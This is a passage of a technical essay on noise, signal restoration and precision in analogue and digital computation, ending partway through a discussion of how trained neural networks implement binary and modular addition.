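In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann observed that when any analogue machine multiplies two numbers, it produces their product plus a small unknown quantity, the noise. In the electrical machines of his day the noise was rarely much below one part in 100, and in mechanical ones it could be as low as one part in 10,000 or 100,000. A precision of one part in 1,000 was easy to achieve, one in 100,000 very difficult, and one in a million impossible. Digital machines have round-off errors, which behave much like noise, but increasing their precision from 10 decimal places to 11 made them only about 10% bigger.

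Errors also build up from stage to stage. If each of 100 stages adds an independent random error of 0.1%, the total is typically about 1%, because the errors partly cancel and their total grows with the square root of the number of stages. If each stage also enlarges the error it receives by 5%, an early error grows about 130-fold over 100 stages. Analogue engineers knew this problem well. Maley quotes a 1963 monograph that recommends a relay for producing a sudden step in voltage. A smooth circuit could approximate the step, but its output would keep a slight slope afterwards, and an integrator further along would turn that slope into a steady drift.

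Von Neumann contrasted computing machines, where a single wrong step can ruin the result, with microphones and radar, where a vast number of small events contribute to one signal and a single mistake changes it only slightly. A weighted sum over thousands of inputs can tolerate errors in the same way. If 10,000 products mostly have the same sign, their sum is on the order of 10,000 times a typical product, while independent errors add up to only about 100 times a typical error.

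### Noise margins and restoration

Digital circuits avoid the build-up by removing small errors at every gate. The rules for doing so involve four voltages. A gate must output at most V_OL for a 0 and at least V_OH for a 1. It must accept anything up to V_IL as a 0 and anything from V_IH upwards as a 1. Designers choose them so that

V_OL < V_IL < V_IH < V_OH,

which makes the limits on outputs stricter than those on inputs. The gaps V_IL − V_OL and V_OH − V_IH are the noise margins.

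MIT's *The digital abstraction*, a set of exercises, includes an inverter that outputs a 0 at 0.5 volts or less and accepts any input up to 1 volt as a 0. The wire between two such gates can therefore add up to 0.5 volts of noise before the second gate might misread a 0. The inverter outputs a 1 at 6 volts or more and accepts any input of at least 3.5 volts as a 1, which leaves a margin of 2.5 volts. If the noise stays within these margins, the second gate again outputs at most 0.5 volts or at least 6, so the noise does not accumulate.

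This only works if the gate amplifies. As the input rises by 2.5 volts, from 1 to 3.5, the inverter's output has to fall by at least 5.5 volts, from at least 6 to at most 0.5, so the average gain over that range is at least 2.2. In the MIT exercises, two other designs fail because their gain never exceeds 1. The input-output curve also has to be fairly flat outside its steep section, so that a disturbed input hardly moves the output.

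The drawback of a digital circuit is that each wire carries only one bit. An analogue wire with noise of ±1% of its range could carry about 50 distinguishable levels, or between five and six bits. Sarpeshkar argues in *Analog Versus Digital* that the most efficient design mixes the two, spreading information over many wires with a suitable signal-to-noise ratio on each. He thought the brain probably works this way. A wide neural network layer also spreads information over many wires, but whether it restores the signal depends on its weights and activation function.

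### Which activation functions restore signals

A tanh unit can restore a noisy signal. In a chain of tanh units with weights of 3 and no bias, each unit computes tanh(3x) from the previous unit's output x. The chain has a stable value near 0.995, since tanh(3 × 0.995) is about 0.995. If noise reduces the signal to 0.8, the next unit outputs 0.984, which removes most of the error. The same happens near −0.995. Near zero, each unit instead roughly triples small differences, which pushes the signal towards one of the two stable values.

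A tanh unit restores signals only if its weights are large enough and its inputs keep its output near -1 or 1. With a weight of 1, its gain never exceeds 1, so a signal of 0.8 passed through a chain of such units shrinks to 0.66, then 0.58, and continues towards zero.

When its weighted sum is positive, a ReLU passes on errors instead of restoring the signal. An error of e in an input with weight w becomes an error of w × e in the output. A weight below 1 shrinks the error, but it shrinks the signal by the same factor. Negative sums all give exactly 0, so a ReLU does remove noise around that one value. ReLU(x − 0.2) blocks any noise smaller than 0.2 when the input should be 0, but passes on every disturbance once the input is well above 0.2. A gate needs two flat regions and a ReLU has one, so training would have to find weights that combine ReLUs, as in the pairs that imitate a step. Many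 language models use smooth relatives of ReLU, which also keep rising for positive sums. Features that share neurons interfere with one another, which is another source of noise that a network would benefit from removing.

Ordinary language models have one restoring step outside the layers. Each forward pass ends with a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one token and discards the scores. Suppose it always picks the highest. If the best token leads 5.0 to 3.2, a disturbance of 0.3 doesn't change the choice, and the next pass starts from the same token as it would have without the disturbance. If the lead is only 3.3 to 3.2, the same disturbance can change the choice, and the model then has to continue from the wrong token. Feng and colleagues attribute the weakness of ordinary language models on analogue hardware to this, since each token joins the context as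 soon as the model writes it and errors cascade. They found that more rounds of refinement narrow the gap between noisy and clean hardware for diffusion models.

### How much precision trained networks need

Engineers routinely store weights with few bits to save memory. *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026) describes the usual trade-off between memory and accuracy. A model with 2 billion parameters takes 8 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight. Using 16 bits halves that with minimal loss of accuracy. The loss is small at 8 bits and moderate at 4 bits with simple rounding, but more careful methods reach 3 or 4 bits with minimal loss.

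Some models use even fewer. A ternary weight can only be −1, 0 or 1, which takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so each input is added, subtracted or skipped. *Hardware Generation and Exploration of Lookup Table-Based Accelerators for 1.58-bit LLM Inference* (2026) lists these changes in accuracy relative to full precision:

| Model | Weights | Activations | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitNet | 1 bit | 8 bits | −3.3% |
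| BitNet b1.58 | 1.58 bits | 8 bits | +1% |
| TernaryLLM | 1.58 bits | 16 bits | −6.2% |

The same paper reports that the gap shrinks as models get larger, and attributes this to training that takes the coarse weights into account. *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B* (2026) stresses that such training differs from rounding the weights of a finished model. When the restriction applies from the start, gradient descent can search for a network that works with three weight values. Its success doesn't imply that the weights of an existing network carried only 1.58 bits of useful information each.

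*TernaryLM* (2026), which trained a ternary language model from scratch, found that coarse weights do the most harm in the layers nearest the network's input and output. Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, counted the weights of 29 ternary models and found that up to 51.5% of a model's weights were zero. If the model with the most zeros were built from resistors, about half its connections would be missing.

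Analogue hardware degrades networks more than these figures might suggest. In Karfakis and Gupta's simulated transfer, Phi-4 lost almost two-thirds of its accuracy until they shifted and rotated the vectors entering the arrays. *State-Dependent Hybrid Computing for Robust and Efficient LLaMA 3.2-1B Inference* (2026) describes a system that switches between noisy analogue and exact digital execution while the model runs, depending on the noise level, the context length and the network's state. In simulation, this reduced the estimated computing resources needed by 45% compared with 16-bit arithmetic, but perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose by about 8.2%.

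Retraining also helps. Li and colleagues leave the original weights on the analogue arrays and train a small additional set to compensate for the hardware. Memory cells with few possible conductances cannot store a tiny change, so the method accumulates small updates until they are large enough to write. The method improved results under simulated noise for Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Most earlier analogue studies of language models went no higher than 1 to 3 billion parameters, according to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026).

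A network can tolerate crude weights and still fail on noisy arrays partly because a few of its activations are far larger than the rest. Suppose a vector contains one value of 60 and many near 0.2. An 8-bit converter that covers −60 to 60 has steps of about 0.47, so it rounds every 0.2 to zero. Litespark's survey of earlier work mentions a method that made 8-bit operation possible without loss by handling such outliers separately at higher precision. Rotating the vectors spreads an outlier over many coordinates, which is probably part of why Karfakis and Gupta's correction worked so well.

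### Coarse weights and graded activations

A network with ternary weights can still have analogue activations. With weights 1, −1 and 0 and inputs 0.37, 0.12 and 0.9, a unit's sum is 0.25. If the first input rises by 0.01, so does the sum, and nothing in the unit corrects the change. A digital-to-analogue converter does the reverse, combining digital inputs with finely graded weights. Weight precision and signal coding are separate properties, so a network's tolerance of coarse weights is evidence only about weight precision.

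Coarse activations are more relevant. The models in the table keep 8 or 16 bits for their activations, and a later version of BitNet uses 4 bits, or 16 levels. Rounding to 16 levels removes any disturbance smaller than half a step, which is a weak kind of restoration, although it comes from the rounding rule and not the learned weights. Rounding also limits how much information each activation can carry. But the levels still form a scale, so if noise moves an activation from level 7 to level 8, the next layer receives a slightly wrong magnitude. In a binary code, going from 7 to 8 changes all four bits, from 0111 to 1000, and an error in a single bit can shift the value by one, two, four or eight steps.

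### Digital, analogue or neither

Whether a 16-level activation counts as digital depends on the definition, which people have disagreed about since the early days of computing. McCulloch, Pitts and von Neumann took part in the Seventh Macy Conference, where, according to *Alan Turing and Neural Computation*, participants used "digital" and "analog" in at least three senses. In one sense the words meant discrete and continuous, and in another they referred to two kinds of machine.

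Maley rejects the first sense. On his account, a representation is analogue if the amount of some physical property specifies the quantity represented, and that amount consistently rises (or consistently falls) as the quantity increases, down to some resolution. The second hand of a clock is analogue even if it ticks, because a larger angle means a later time. A digital representation encodes a numeral instead. When a binary number goes from 9 (1001) to 10 (1010), one voltage rises, one falls and two stay the same.

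The philosopher John Haugeland called a device with discrete voltage steps plainly digital. Maley replies that hybrid computers needed converters between their analogue and digital parts, but a step-function generator could feed an analogue component directly. He accepts an odd consequence of his definition, which is that each bit in a digital computer is a small analogue representation, since the higher voltage stands for the larger digit.

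On this account, the choice of activation function hardly affects whether a single artificial unit is analogue. Step functions, tanh and ReLU never decrease as the weighted sum increases, so the output of each, if it represents anything, is an analogue representation of that sum. This is true even of a threshold gate, which has only two output levels. Units form a digital code only when several of them serve as the digits of one number, like the inputs of the converter. To find out whether a trained network is digital in this sense, researchers would have to look for numerals spread across groups of units. Some units would not be analogue either. For example, if a neuron responds most strongly to medium-sized objects and less to smaller and larger ones, its activation is not an analogue representation of size.

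Von Neumann thought the brain was partly digital and partly analogue. He thought nerve impulses were mainly all-or-none, like binary digits, but that many processes in the body also pass through chemical or mechanical stages. In the control of blood pressure, for example, nerves signal the pressure in pulses, and muscles respond by changing the flow of blood, which changes the nerves' signals. He also considered the neuron itself a complicated analogue device, as are vacuum tubes and relays. He therefore proposed calling something an all-or-none organ if it behaves that way under its normal operating conditions. *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) quotes his later statement that the nervous system has a "prima facie digital character", and notes that Paul and Patricia Churchland put more weight on the analogue features.

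His test is the most useful of the three for trained networks, because it depends on how a unit operates in practice. The tanh unit with a weight of 3 is an all-or-none organ if its inputs are always close to −1 or 1. If they stay between −0.1 and 0.1, the same unit is an analogue amplifier. A ReLU unit may be off for most inputs and graded for the rest. Von Neumann admitted that his test relies on what an organ appears to be intended for, and nobody intended a trained unit for anything. The network's normal inputs can replace intention, so the test is whether the unit's recorded activations cluster around two values.

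Gualtiero Piccinini and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar argue that neural computation in the brain is neither digital nor analogue. *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (Piccinini, 2021) summarises their reasoning. The relevant features of a train of nerve impulses are their frequency or timing, which digital signals lack. Analogue signals, as Piccinini defines them, vary continuously, whereas impulses are mostly all-or-none. On this view, neural computation therefore needs its own category. Piccinini also says that if he adopts Maley's definition, he agrees with Maley's main conclusion that the brain is an analogue computer, so a good part of their disagreement is about how to define "analogue".

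The argument does not carry over to standard artificial units, which have no impulses. A ReLU unit outputs one graded number for each input, so on Piccinini's definitions it is close to analogue, apart from working in separate time steps. A threshold gate, by contrast, outputs a digit. A language model would be mixed, because its tokens are symbols from a finite vocabulary and its activations are graded. It converts discrete symbols to magnitudes and back for every token it writes, rather like von Neumann's example of blood pressure.

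## Binary addition in a designed adder and in trained networks

Binary addition has both digital and analogue solutions, and it is simple enough that researchers can understand what every weight in a small network does. Several researchers have trained small networks on it and then worked out how the networks add.

### The ripple-carry adder

Adding in binary works like adding in columns on paper. At position k, the adder takes one bit from each number, a_k and b_k, plus the carry c_k from the position below. Their total is 0, 1, 2 or 3, which takes two bits to write down. The sum bit s_k stays in the column and the new carry moves up:

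a_k + b_k + c_k = s_k + 2c_(k+1).

A circuit called a full adder does this for one column:

- sum bit = (a XOR b) XOR c
- carry out = (a AND b) OR ((a XOR b) AND c)

Both formulas use a XOR b, so the circuit computes it once and needs five gates in total (two XORs, two ANDs and an OR). A ripple-carry adder is a row of full adders, each passing its carry to the next. This is how it adds 5 (0101) and 3 (0011):

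| Position | a | b | Carry in | Total | Sum bit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ones) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (twos) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 (fours) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 (eights) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sum bits, read from the bottom up, are 1000, or 8. If the second number were 2 instead of 3, the answer would be 0111, so changing its lowest bit changes all four output bits. The top bit can't settle until the carry has passed through every column. For 8-bit numbers, the longest path to the final carry goes through one XOR gate and then an AND and an OR in each column, for a total of 17 gates. Designers who need more speed use carry-lookahead adders, which work out the carries for blocks of bits in advance but use more gates.

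### Adding with threshold gates

Threshold gates can implement a full adder with two gates instead of five. One gate computes the carry out, which is the majority of a, b and c. The other computes the sum bit as a + b + c − 2 × (carry out), which is always 0 or 1. In a chain of these pairs, the carry still has to ripple through from one pair to the next.

Larger weights remove the wait. Take only the lowest n bits of each number. They represent at most 2^n − 1 each, so their sum is at most 2^(n+1) − 2 and fits in n + 1 bits. The top one of those bits, worth 2^n, is the carry into position n. Therefore

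c_n = 1 exactly when Σ 2^i(a_i + b_i) ≥ 2^n, with i running from 0 to n − 1.

A single threshold gate can compute this directly from the inputs. Its weighted sum works like a digital-to-analogue converter for both numbers at once, and its step compares the resulting magnitude with 2^n. One layer of such gates produces all the carries together. A second layer then computes every sum bit as

s_k = a_k + b_k + c_k − 2c_(k+1).

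For 5 + 3, the lowest bits add up to 2, the lowest two to 4, the lowest three to 8, and all four to 8. The thresholds are 2, 4, 8 and 16, so the carries are 1, 1, 1 and 0, as in the ripple-carry adder. The first three sums equal their thresholds, so a physical gate should have its threshold half a step lower, at 1.5, 3.5 or 7.5.

This threshold adder has two layers however long the numbers are. For 8-bit numbers it needs 16 gates, compared with 40 for the ripple-carry adder. But its weights double with every position. The gate for the last carry of an 8-bit addition has weights from 1 to 128 and must distinguish a total of 255 from one of 256, so the adder needs a very accurate analogue sum, as does the gate that compares two binary numbers.

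### A network that learned doubling weights

In *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* (2023), Casey Primozic trained feedforward networks to add two 8-bit numbers. He encoded each of the 16 input bits as −1 for 0 or +1 for 1, and the network produced all eight output bits at once. Totals above 255 wrapped round, so 255 + 1 gave 0. He hoped the units would become logic gates arranged like a binary adder, and thought that moving a carry from the lowest bit to the highest might take at least eight layers.

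A five-layer network learned the task easily, so he kept making it smaller. The smallest network that still scored perfectly had layers of 12, 10 and 8 units, with 422 weights and biases. His check covered 32,385 pairs of numbers, about half of the 65,536 possible ordered pairs.

To make the weights easier to read, he repeatedly rounded those that were already close to values such as 0.25 or 1 and then continued training. In the first layer, the weights roughly doubled from one bit to the next, with matching weights for the two numbers. The doubling is also visible in weights that he didn't round. One unit has weights of about 0.41, 0.82 and 1.65 on the lowest three bits of each number, almost nothing on the other bits, and a bias of about −0.40. (This reads his table with the lowest bit first, the only order in which the pattern makes sense.) If N is the total of the two three-bit numbers,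 this unit's weighted sum is approximately

0.82 × (N − 7.5).

It changes from negative to positive between N = 7 and N = 8, where three bits produce a carry. With a step activation function, this unit would be the threshold gate for c₃.

The first layer used an activation function that Primozic had designed, rather than a step. The function looks like one period of a flattened sine wave, and the first-layer outputs rose and fell as the total increased. The three units he plotted had periods of 8, 4 and 32. The later layers, which used tanh, combined these waves and flattened their tops and bottoms, pushing the outputs towards −1 and 1.

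### Why waves can add

Each bit of a number switches on and off at regular intervals as the number counts up. The lowest bit goes 0, 1, 0, 1, the next goes 0, 0, 1, 1, and the one after that stays at 0 for four numbers and then at 1 for four. In general, bit k of a total N repeats every 2^(k+1), so a sine wave with that period has the right sign everywhere:

s_k = 1 exactly when sin(π(N + ½)/2^k) < 0.

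The ½ places the zero crossings between whole numbers. For 5 + 3, N is 8, and the sines for bits 0 to 3 are 1, 0.71, 0.38 and −0.20. Only the sine for bit 3 is negative, so the result is 1000 in binary. No unit has to compute a carry. Wrapping also needs no extra work, because bit 7 has a period of 256, so a total of 300 gives the same eight bits as a total of 44.

But the high bits leave little room for error. Next to a switching point, the sine for bit k is only sin(π/2^(k+1)) away from zero, which is 0.38 for bit 2 but about 0.012 for bit 7. The later layers must magnify this value into a clear −1 or 1. The threshold adder has the same difficulty separating 255 from 256.

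### How much the activation function helped

Primozic's activation function is well suited to binary addition. Bit k of a sum depends only on bits 0 to k of the two numbers. The total of those lower parts lies between 0 and 2^(k+2) − 2, and as it rises through that range, bit k goes 0, 1, 0, 1, with three equally spaced switches. Primozic explains in his companion post, *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks*, that the function crosses zero three times, symmetrically around the origin. It therefore also goes low, high, low, high with equal spacing. With suitable weights, a single unit of this kind can produce any one of the output bits, so eight units could do the whole addition.

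Primozic had designed the function for a different purpose, to let one unit compute any logic function of two inputs, including XOR. Suppose the inputs are −1 or 1, both weights are 1 and the bias is −1. The sum is −3 if both inputs are −1, −1 if they differ, and 1 if both are 1. The function maps these sums to −1, 1 and −1, which is XOR. XOR also gives the lowest bit of a sum, so a function that lets one unit compute XOR already provides part of addition. He wrote that the result "almost felt like cheating".

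When he used sin(x) in the first layer instead, the network found much the same solution, with weights that were fractions of π, as the formula above would predict. So the solution doesn't depend on the details of his function. With tanh in every layer, he could not get a network of this size to learn the task. This doesn't prove that tanh networks can't add, since only one person tried, and with very small networks. The two-layer threshold adder would need at least 16 first-layer units in this design, eight for carries and eight to pass on a_k + b_k, and his network had 12.

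### Adding one column at a time

A recurrent network feeds its units' outputs back in as inputs at the next step, so it can retain information. If it receives one pair of bits per step, starting with the lowest-order pair, it only has to store the carry between steps and distinguish four possible totals at each step, however long the numbers are.

In *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets* (2015), a network with added memory stacks read problems such as "101+1=" as text. In one trained network, a stack switched between two states to record the carry. In the training problems, the two numbers had fewer than 20 digits in total. Some networks then solved problems with up to 60 digits, but others overfitted.

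Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, obtained an exact adder without gradient descent. They used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the better ones, and scored each network on both its errors and its size. This allowed them to include activation functions that gradient descent handles badly, such as floor, which rounds down to a whole number. The best network computed

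carry out = floor((a + b + c)/2), and sum bit = a + b + c − 2 × (carry out).

The second formula is the same as in the threshold adder. The training set was all 400 pairs of numbers up to 20, and Lan and colleagues proved that the network correctly adds numbers of any length. The best of the standard recurrent networks they trained for comparison scored 79.4%.

The designed adder is exact in theory, but a physical version would be fragile. When a + b + c is 2, the floor function receives exactly 1. If noise lowers that input to 0.999, the function returns 0 and the carry is lost.

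### Anselmi's two-unit adder

Anselmi (2026), in *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, used gradient descent and ordinary tanh units, and needed only two of them. At each step t the network computes

h_t = tanh(W_ih x_t + W_hh h_(t−1) + b_h), and y_t = W_fc h_t + b_fc,

where x_t is the pair of input bits, h_t holds the two units' outputs and y_t contains two scores, one for each possible sum bit. The network outputs the bit with the higher score. One final pair of zeros lets it write out the last carry. The whole network has 16 weights and biases.

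The unusual part is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The standard choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct bit. It keeps pushing p towards 1 even when the answer is already right, and Anselmi argues that this drives the weights up and makes the network's memory fragile. His loss depends on p as follows:

- below 0.90, it is −log p, as usual
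- from 0.90 to 0.98, it is zero
- above 0.98, it is −log(1 − p + 10⁻⁷), which pushes p back down

He trained networks on all 256 additions of numbers with up to four bits, then on the 64 additions with up to three bits and the 16 with up to two. In the run he describes for the 256 additions, the loss stayed low for thousands of passes through the data and then dropped to exactly zero at pass 8,717. The 16 additions took 302,834 passes, and he had to alternate gradient descent with adjustments to one parameter at a time.

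Anselmi calls this sudden drop a topological phase transition to Boolean logic. But some of the suddenness comes from the loss function, which jumps at the edges of its zero zone. In the 16-addition run, the last loss he lists before zero is 0.002398. That is an average over 48 predictions, three for each addition, and a single prediction with p at about 0.89 would be enough to produce it. The drop to zero may therefore have been one prediction crossing 0.90 after the network had otherwise settled.

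The proof that the network adds correctly is much stronger evidence. It concerns a simplified version of one trained network, with weights that Anselmi rounded and adjusted by hand. In this version the past affects the next step only through one number,

Z = −0.4h₁ − 0.25h₂,

and the sum bit is 1 if Y = 4h₁ + h₂ + 1 is positive. A value of Z between −0.058 and 0.015 means no carry, and a value between 0.21 and 0.283 means a carry. The proof calculates where every starting point in these two intervals can go:

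| Carry in | a + b | Z afterwards | Carry out | Y | Sum bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.012 to 0.006 | 0 | at most −0.38 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.049 to −0.038 | 0 | at least 0.07 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.215 to 0.276 | 1 | at most −0.47 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.051 to −0.035 | 0 | at least 0.11 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.226 to 0.277 | 1 | at most −0.47 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.216 to 0.244 | 1 | at least 0.05 | 1 |

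All six rows agree with the full adder, and Z always falls strictly inside the correct interval. Each step therefore leaves the network in a valid state for the next, so it can keep adding indefinitely. For 5 + 3, Z starts at 0 and moves to 0.269, 0.272, 0.273 and −0.040. Over the same steps, Y is −0.55, −0.52, −0.52 and 0.19, which gives the bits 0, 0, 0 and 1, lowest first.

This is restoration, performed by tanh units trained with gradient descent, but the noise margin is small. The values in the table guarantee correct addition if noise shifts Z by up to about 0.005 per step, while the gap between the two intervals is 0.195.

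Because every result lies strictly inside its interval, the proof also covers all weights sufficiently close to the rounded ones. It does not cover the original trained weights, though these passed extensive tests, including every sum of numbers with up to 14 bits and difficult cases a million bits long. Anselmi makes the stronger claim that a properly optimised network "inevitably" converges to such a solution. The proof shows that exact solutions fill a region of the space of possible weights, but gradient descent could still miss that region.

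### Digital states without all-or-none units

Anselmi's rounded network stores its carry as one of two well-separated values, but it does so in a weighted combination of two units that are not individually two-valued. Starting from Z = 0, the pair (h₁, h₂) becomes about (−0.60, 1.00) if both input bits are 0, and (−0.42, 0.85) if one of them is 1. The signs are the same in both cases but the sum bits differ, so replacing the units with hard steps would break the adder. A test that checks units one at a time for two-valued behaviour would miss the digital carry.

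Other recurrent adders do have all-or-none units. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020), Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained networks of 20 tanh units to add in base 2 and base 4, with noise in each unit's weighted sum. Training pushed the units' outputs towards −1 and 1, where noise in the sum has little effect on the output. In a base-4 adder, six units had outputs close to −1 or 1 and the rest stayed near zero. Only one of the six fed back into the network, presumably to pass the carry to the next step.

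*Separation of Memory and Processing in Dual Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes a network that matches a circuit diagram even more closely. In this network, which had learned to add in base 2, one unit held the carry, another held the previous carry, and a third acted as an XOR gate.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained their networks with ordinary cross-entropy, and the networks reached 100% accuracy on the training and validation data. This counts against Anselmi's view that cross-entropy is fundamentally unsuitable for exact algorithms. However, they did not test addition on very long inputs. They ran that test only on two language-recognition tasks, where the networks stayed accurate for a million symbols.

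### Depth, precision and longer numbers

The designs differ mainly in whether they spend time or precision:

| Adder | Sequential depth for n bits | Weights as n grows | Effect of small disturbances | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple-carry | About 2n gates | None | Every gate removes them | Add more full adders |
| Two-layer threshold | 2 layers | Largest is 2^(n−1) | Removed if the total error is below half a step | Add gates with larger weights |
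| Primozic | 3 layers, for n = 8 | Roughly double with each bit | Can flip a bit near a switching point | Train a new network |
| Lan and colleagues | n + 1 steps | Unchanged | Can erase a carry | Proved for any length |
| Anselmi | n + 1 steps | Unchanged | Removed if small enough | Proved for any length, with rounded weights |

The networks that add everything at once are fast but need more precision for every extra bit. An 8-bit version is easy to run on a digital chip, but a 32-bit version would strain the usual 16-bit and 32-bit number formats. The recurrent adders take longer on longer numbers but need no extra precision. Like the ripple-carry adder, they reuse one small operation, so training on numbers of only a few bits can be enough.

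### What decides between an analogue and a digital solution

Primozic's network and the recurrent adders differ in input format, activation function and loss, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Other experiments help separate the effects of these three differences.

The input format determines which bits a network can combine in one weighted sum. In Primozic's network, every first-layer unit receives all 16 bits, so it can turn both numbers into a single magnitude immediately, whereas a recurrent adder receives only two bits at a time.

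Networks that receive all the bits at once don't always learn an analogue solution, though. Zhechev and Walas (2026), in *NCPU*, trained neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all follow the same learned rule and respond only to nearby cells. All the input bits were on the grid from the start, as patches, and the training used ordinary squared error. The networks learned something like a ripple-carry adder. A carry moved across the grid as a wave, and each additional bit in its path delayed the answer by about 3.5 steps. With one hidden channel switched off, an 8-bit adder still got 90% of additions without carries right, but only 18% of those in which a carry travelled through at least three bits.

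So the important factor is probably how many bits a unit can combine directly, not whether they arrive together or in sequence. A local rule also extends to longer numbers. Networks that Zhechev and Walas trained on three-bit additions got at least 98% of the output bits right on eight-bit additions.

Their adders also show that a network can carry as a digital circuit does without keeping its signals as steady. The two 8-bit adders they tested on all 65,536 input pairs made six and seven errors. But when they ran four trained adders beyond the 128 steps used in training, three had lost most of their correct answers by step 256.

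Training data can override the effect of connectivity. In *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) studied fully connected ReLU networks that receive all the bits at once, the setting that favours an analogue sum. Each training example showed one local step, such as adding two bits or moving a carry, rather than a complete addition, and 40 examples cover the addition of 10-bit numbers. The paper proves that averaging enough extremely wide networks gives an exact ripple-carry adder with high probability. Software outside the networks restores the output to 0s and 1s by rounding it after every step, and longer numbers require retraining.

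The activation function seems to affect how easily training finds a solution more than which solutions exist. Units with steps can build the same low, high, low, high pattern as Primozic's function if three of them work together. Anselmi gives an example with three recurrent units. If A is −1, 1, 3 or 5 when the column total is 0, 1, 2 or 3, then

sign(A) − sign(A − 2) + sign(A − 4)

is −1, 1, −1 or 1, which is the sum bit. A wave-shaped function does this with one unit, and that saving probably explains much of Primozic's success with such a small network.

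The loss and the training noise mostly affect whether a network restores its signals. Anselmi's loss and the noise used by Oliva and Lago-Fernández both led to well-separated states, but their networks already received the numbers one column at a time. Training Primozic's network with either method would help test this. The outputs might be cleaner, but every first-layer unit could still add up all the bits at once, so the network would be under little pressure to learn to carry.

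## Modular addition and the arithmetic of language models

Modular addition, written (a + b) mod p, gives the remainder after dividing a + b by p. A twelve-hour clock uses p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, and Primozic's 8-bit adder used p = 256. The operation has become a standard test case for researchers who study how networks compute. The method they found in trained networks is very different from the one an engineer would choose.

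### The engineer's method and the network's task

If a and b are both smaller than p, their sum is smaller than 2p, so a circuit needs at most one subtraction:

1. Add a and b.
2. Compare the sum with p.
3. If the sum is at least p, subtract p.

When p = 7, the sum 5 + 4 = 9 is at least 7, so the answer is 9 − 7 = 2. When p = 113, each number takes seven bits, and about 100 standard gates are enough for an adder, a subtractor and a selector that picks the right result.

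In the usual version of the task, the network's input contains no information about the numbers' digits or order. Each number is a separate token, and at the start of training the vector for 5 is no more similar to the vector for 4 than to the vector for 90. An engineer given only arbitrary symbols could build a lookup table of all 113² = 12,769 answers, but someone would have to fill in every entry.

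In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on 30% of those entries. It had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 ReLU units. The network soon got all its training examples right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen 70% rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Memorised answers could not have supplied the unseen entries, so the network must have learned a rule.

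### Adding angles instead of numbers

Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents each number as an angle. The angle for a is wa, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency. The network stores this angle as a point on a circle with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding the angles for a and b gives the angle for a + b. Increasing a number by p brings its point back to where it started, so the sum wraps around modulo p without a separate step.

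Since the network has coordinates and not the angles themselves, it relies on two trigonometric identities:

- cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
- sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives every candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. This last step is an ordinary weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed weights for each candidate. The identities are harder for a network, because they multiply one activation by another. Attention can do this, but a single weighted sum cannot.

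With p = 7 and k = 1, each step round the circle is 51.4°, so 5 has coordinates (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 has coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). For 5 + 4, the first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) is the position of 2, which is 5 + 4 modulo 7.

A single frequency leaves the neighbouring candidates with fairly high scores, so the network adds up the scores from several:

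| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The correct answer leads by 0.38 with the first frequency alone and by 3.5 with all three. The need for several frequencies grows with p. When p = 113, the best wrong answer scores 0.998 on any single frequency, almost as high as the correct answer's 1. Nanda's network relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

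The evidence that the network works this way is strong. Waves of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) at the five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of these frequencies significantly increased the error, while removing everything else reduced the error by 70%. Replacing the activations of 433 of the 512 units with simple formulas in a single frequency raised the error by only 3%.

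### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the clock and asked whether networks always learn it. They trained transformers with p = 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, which always gives both inputs the same weight. Constant attention can only add the two input vectors, so it cannot do the multiplication that the clock requires.

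Those networks used the midpoint of the two points on the circle, which is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

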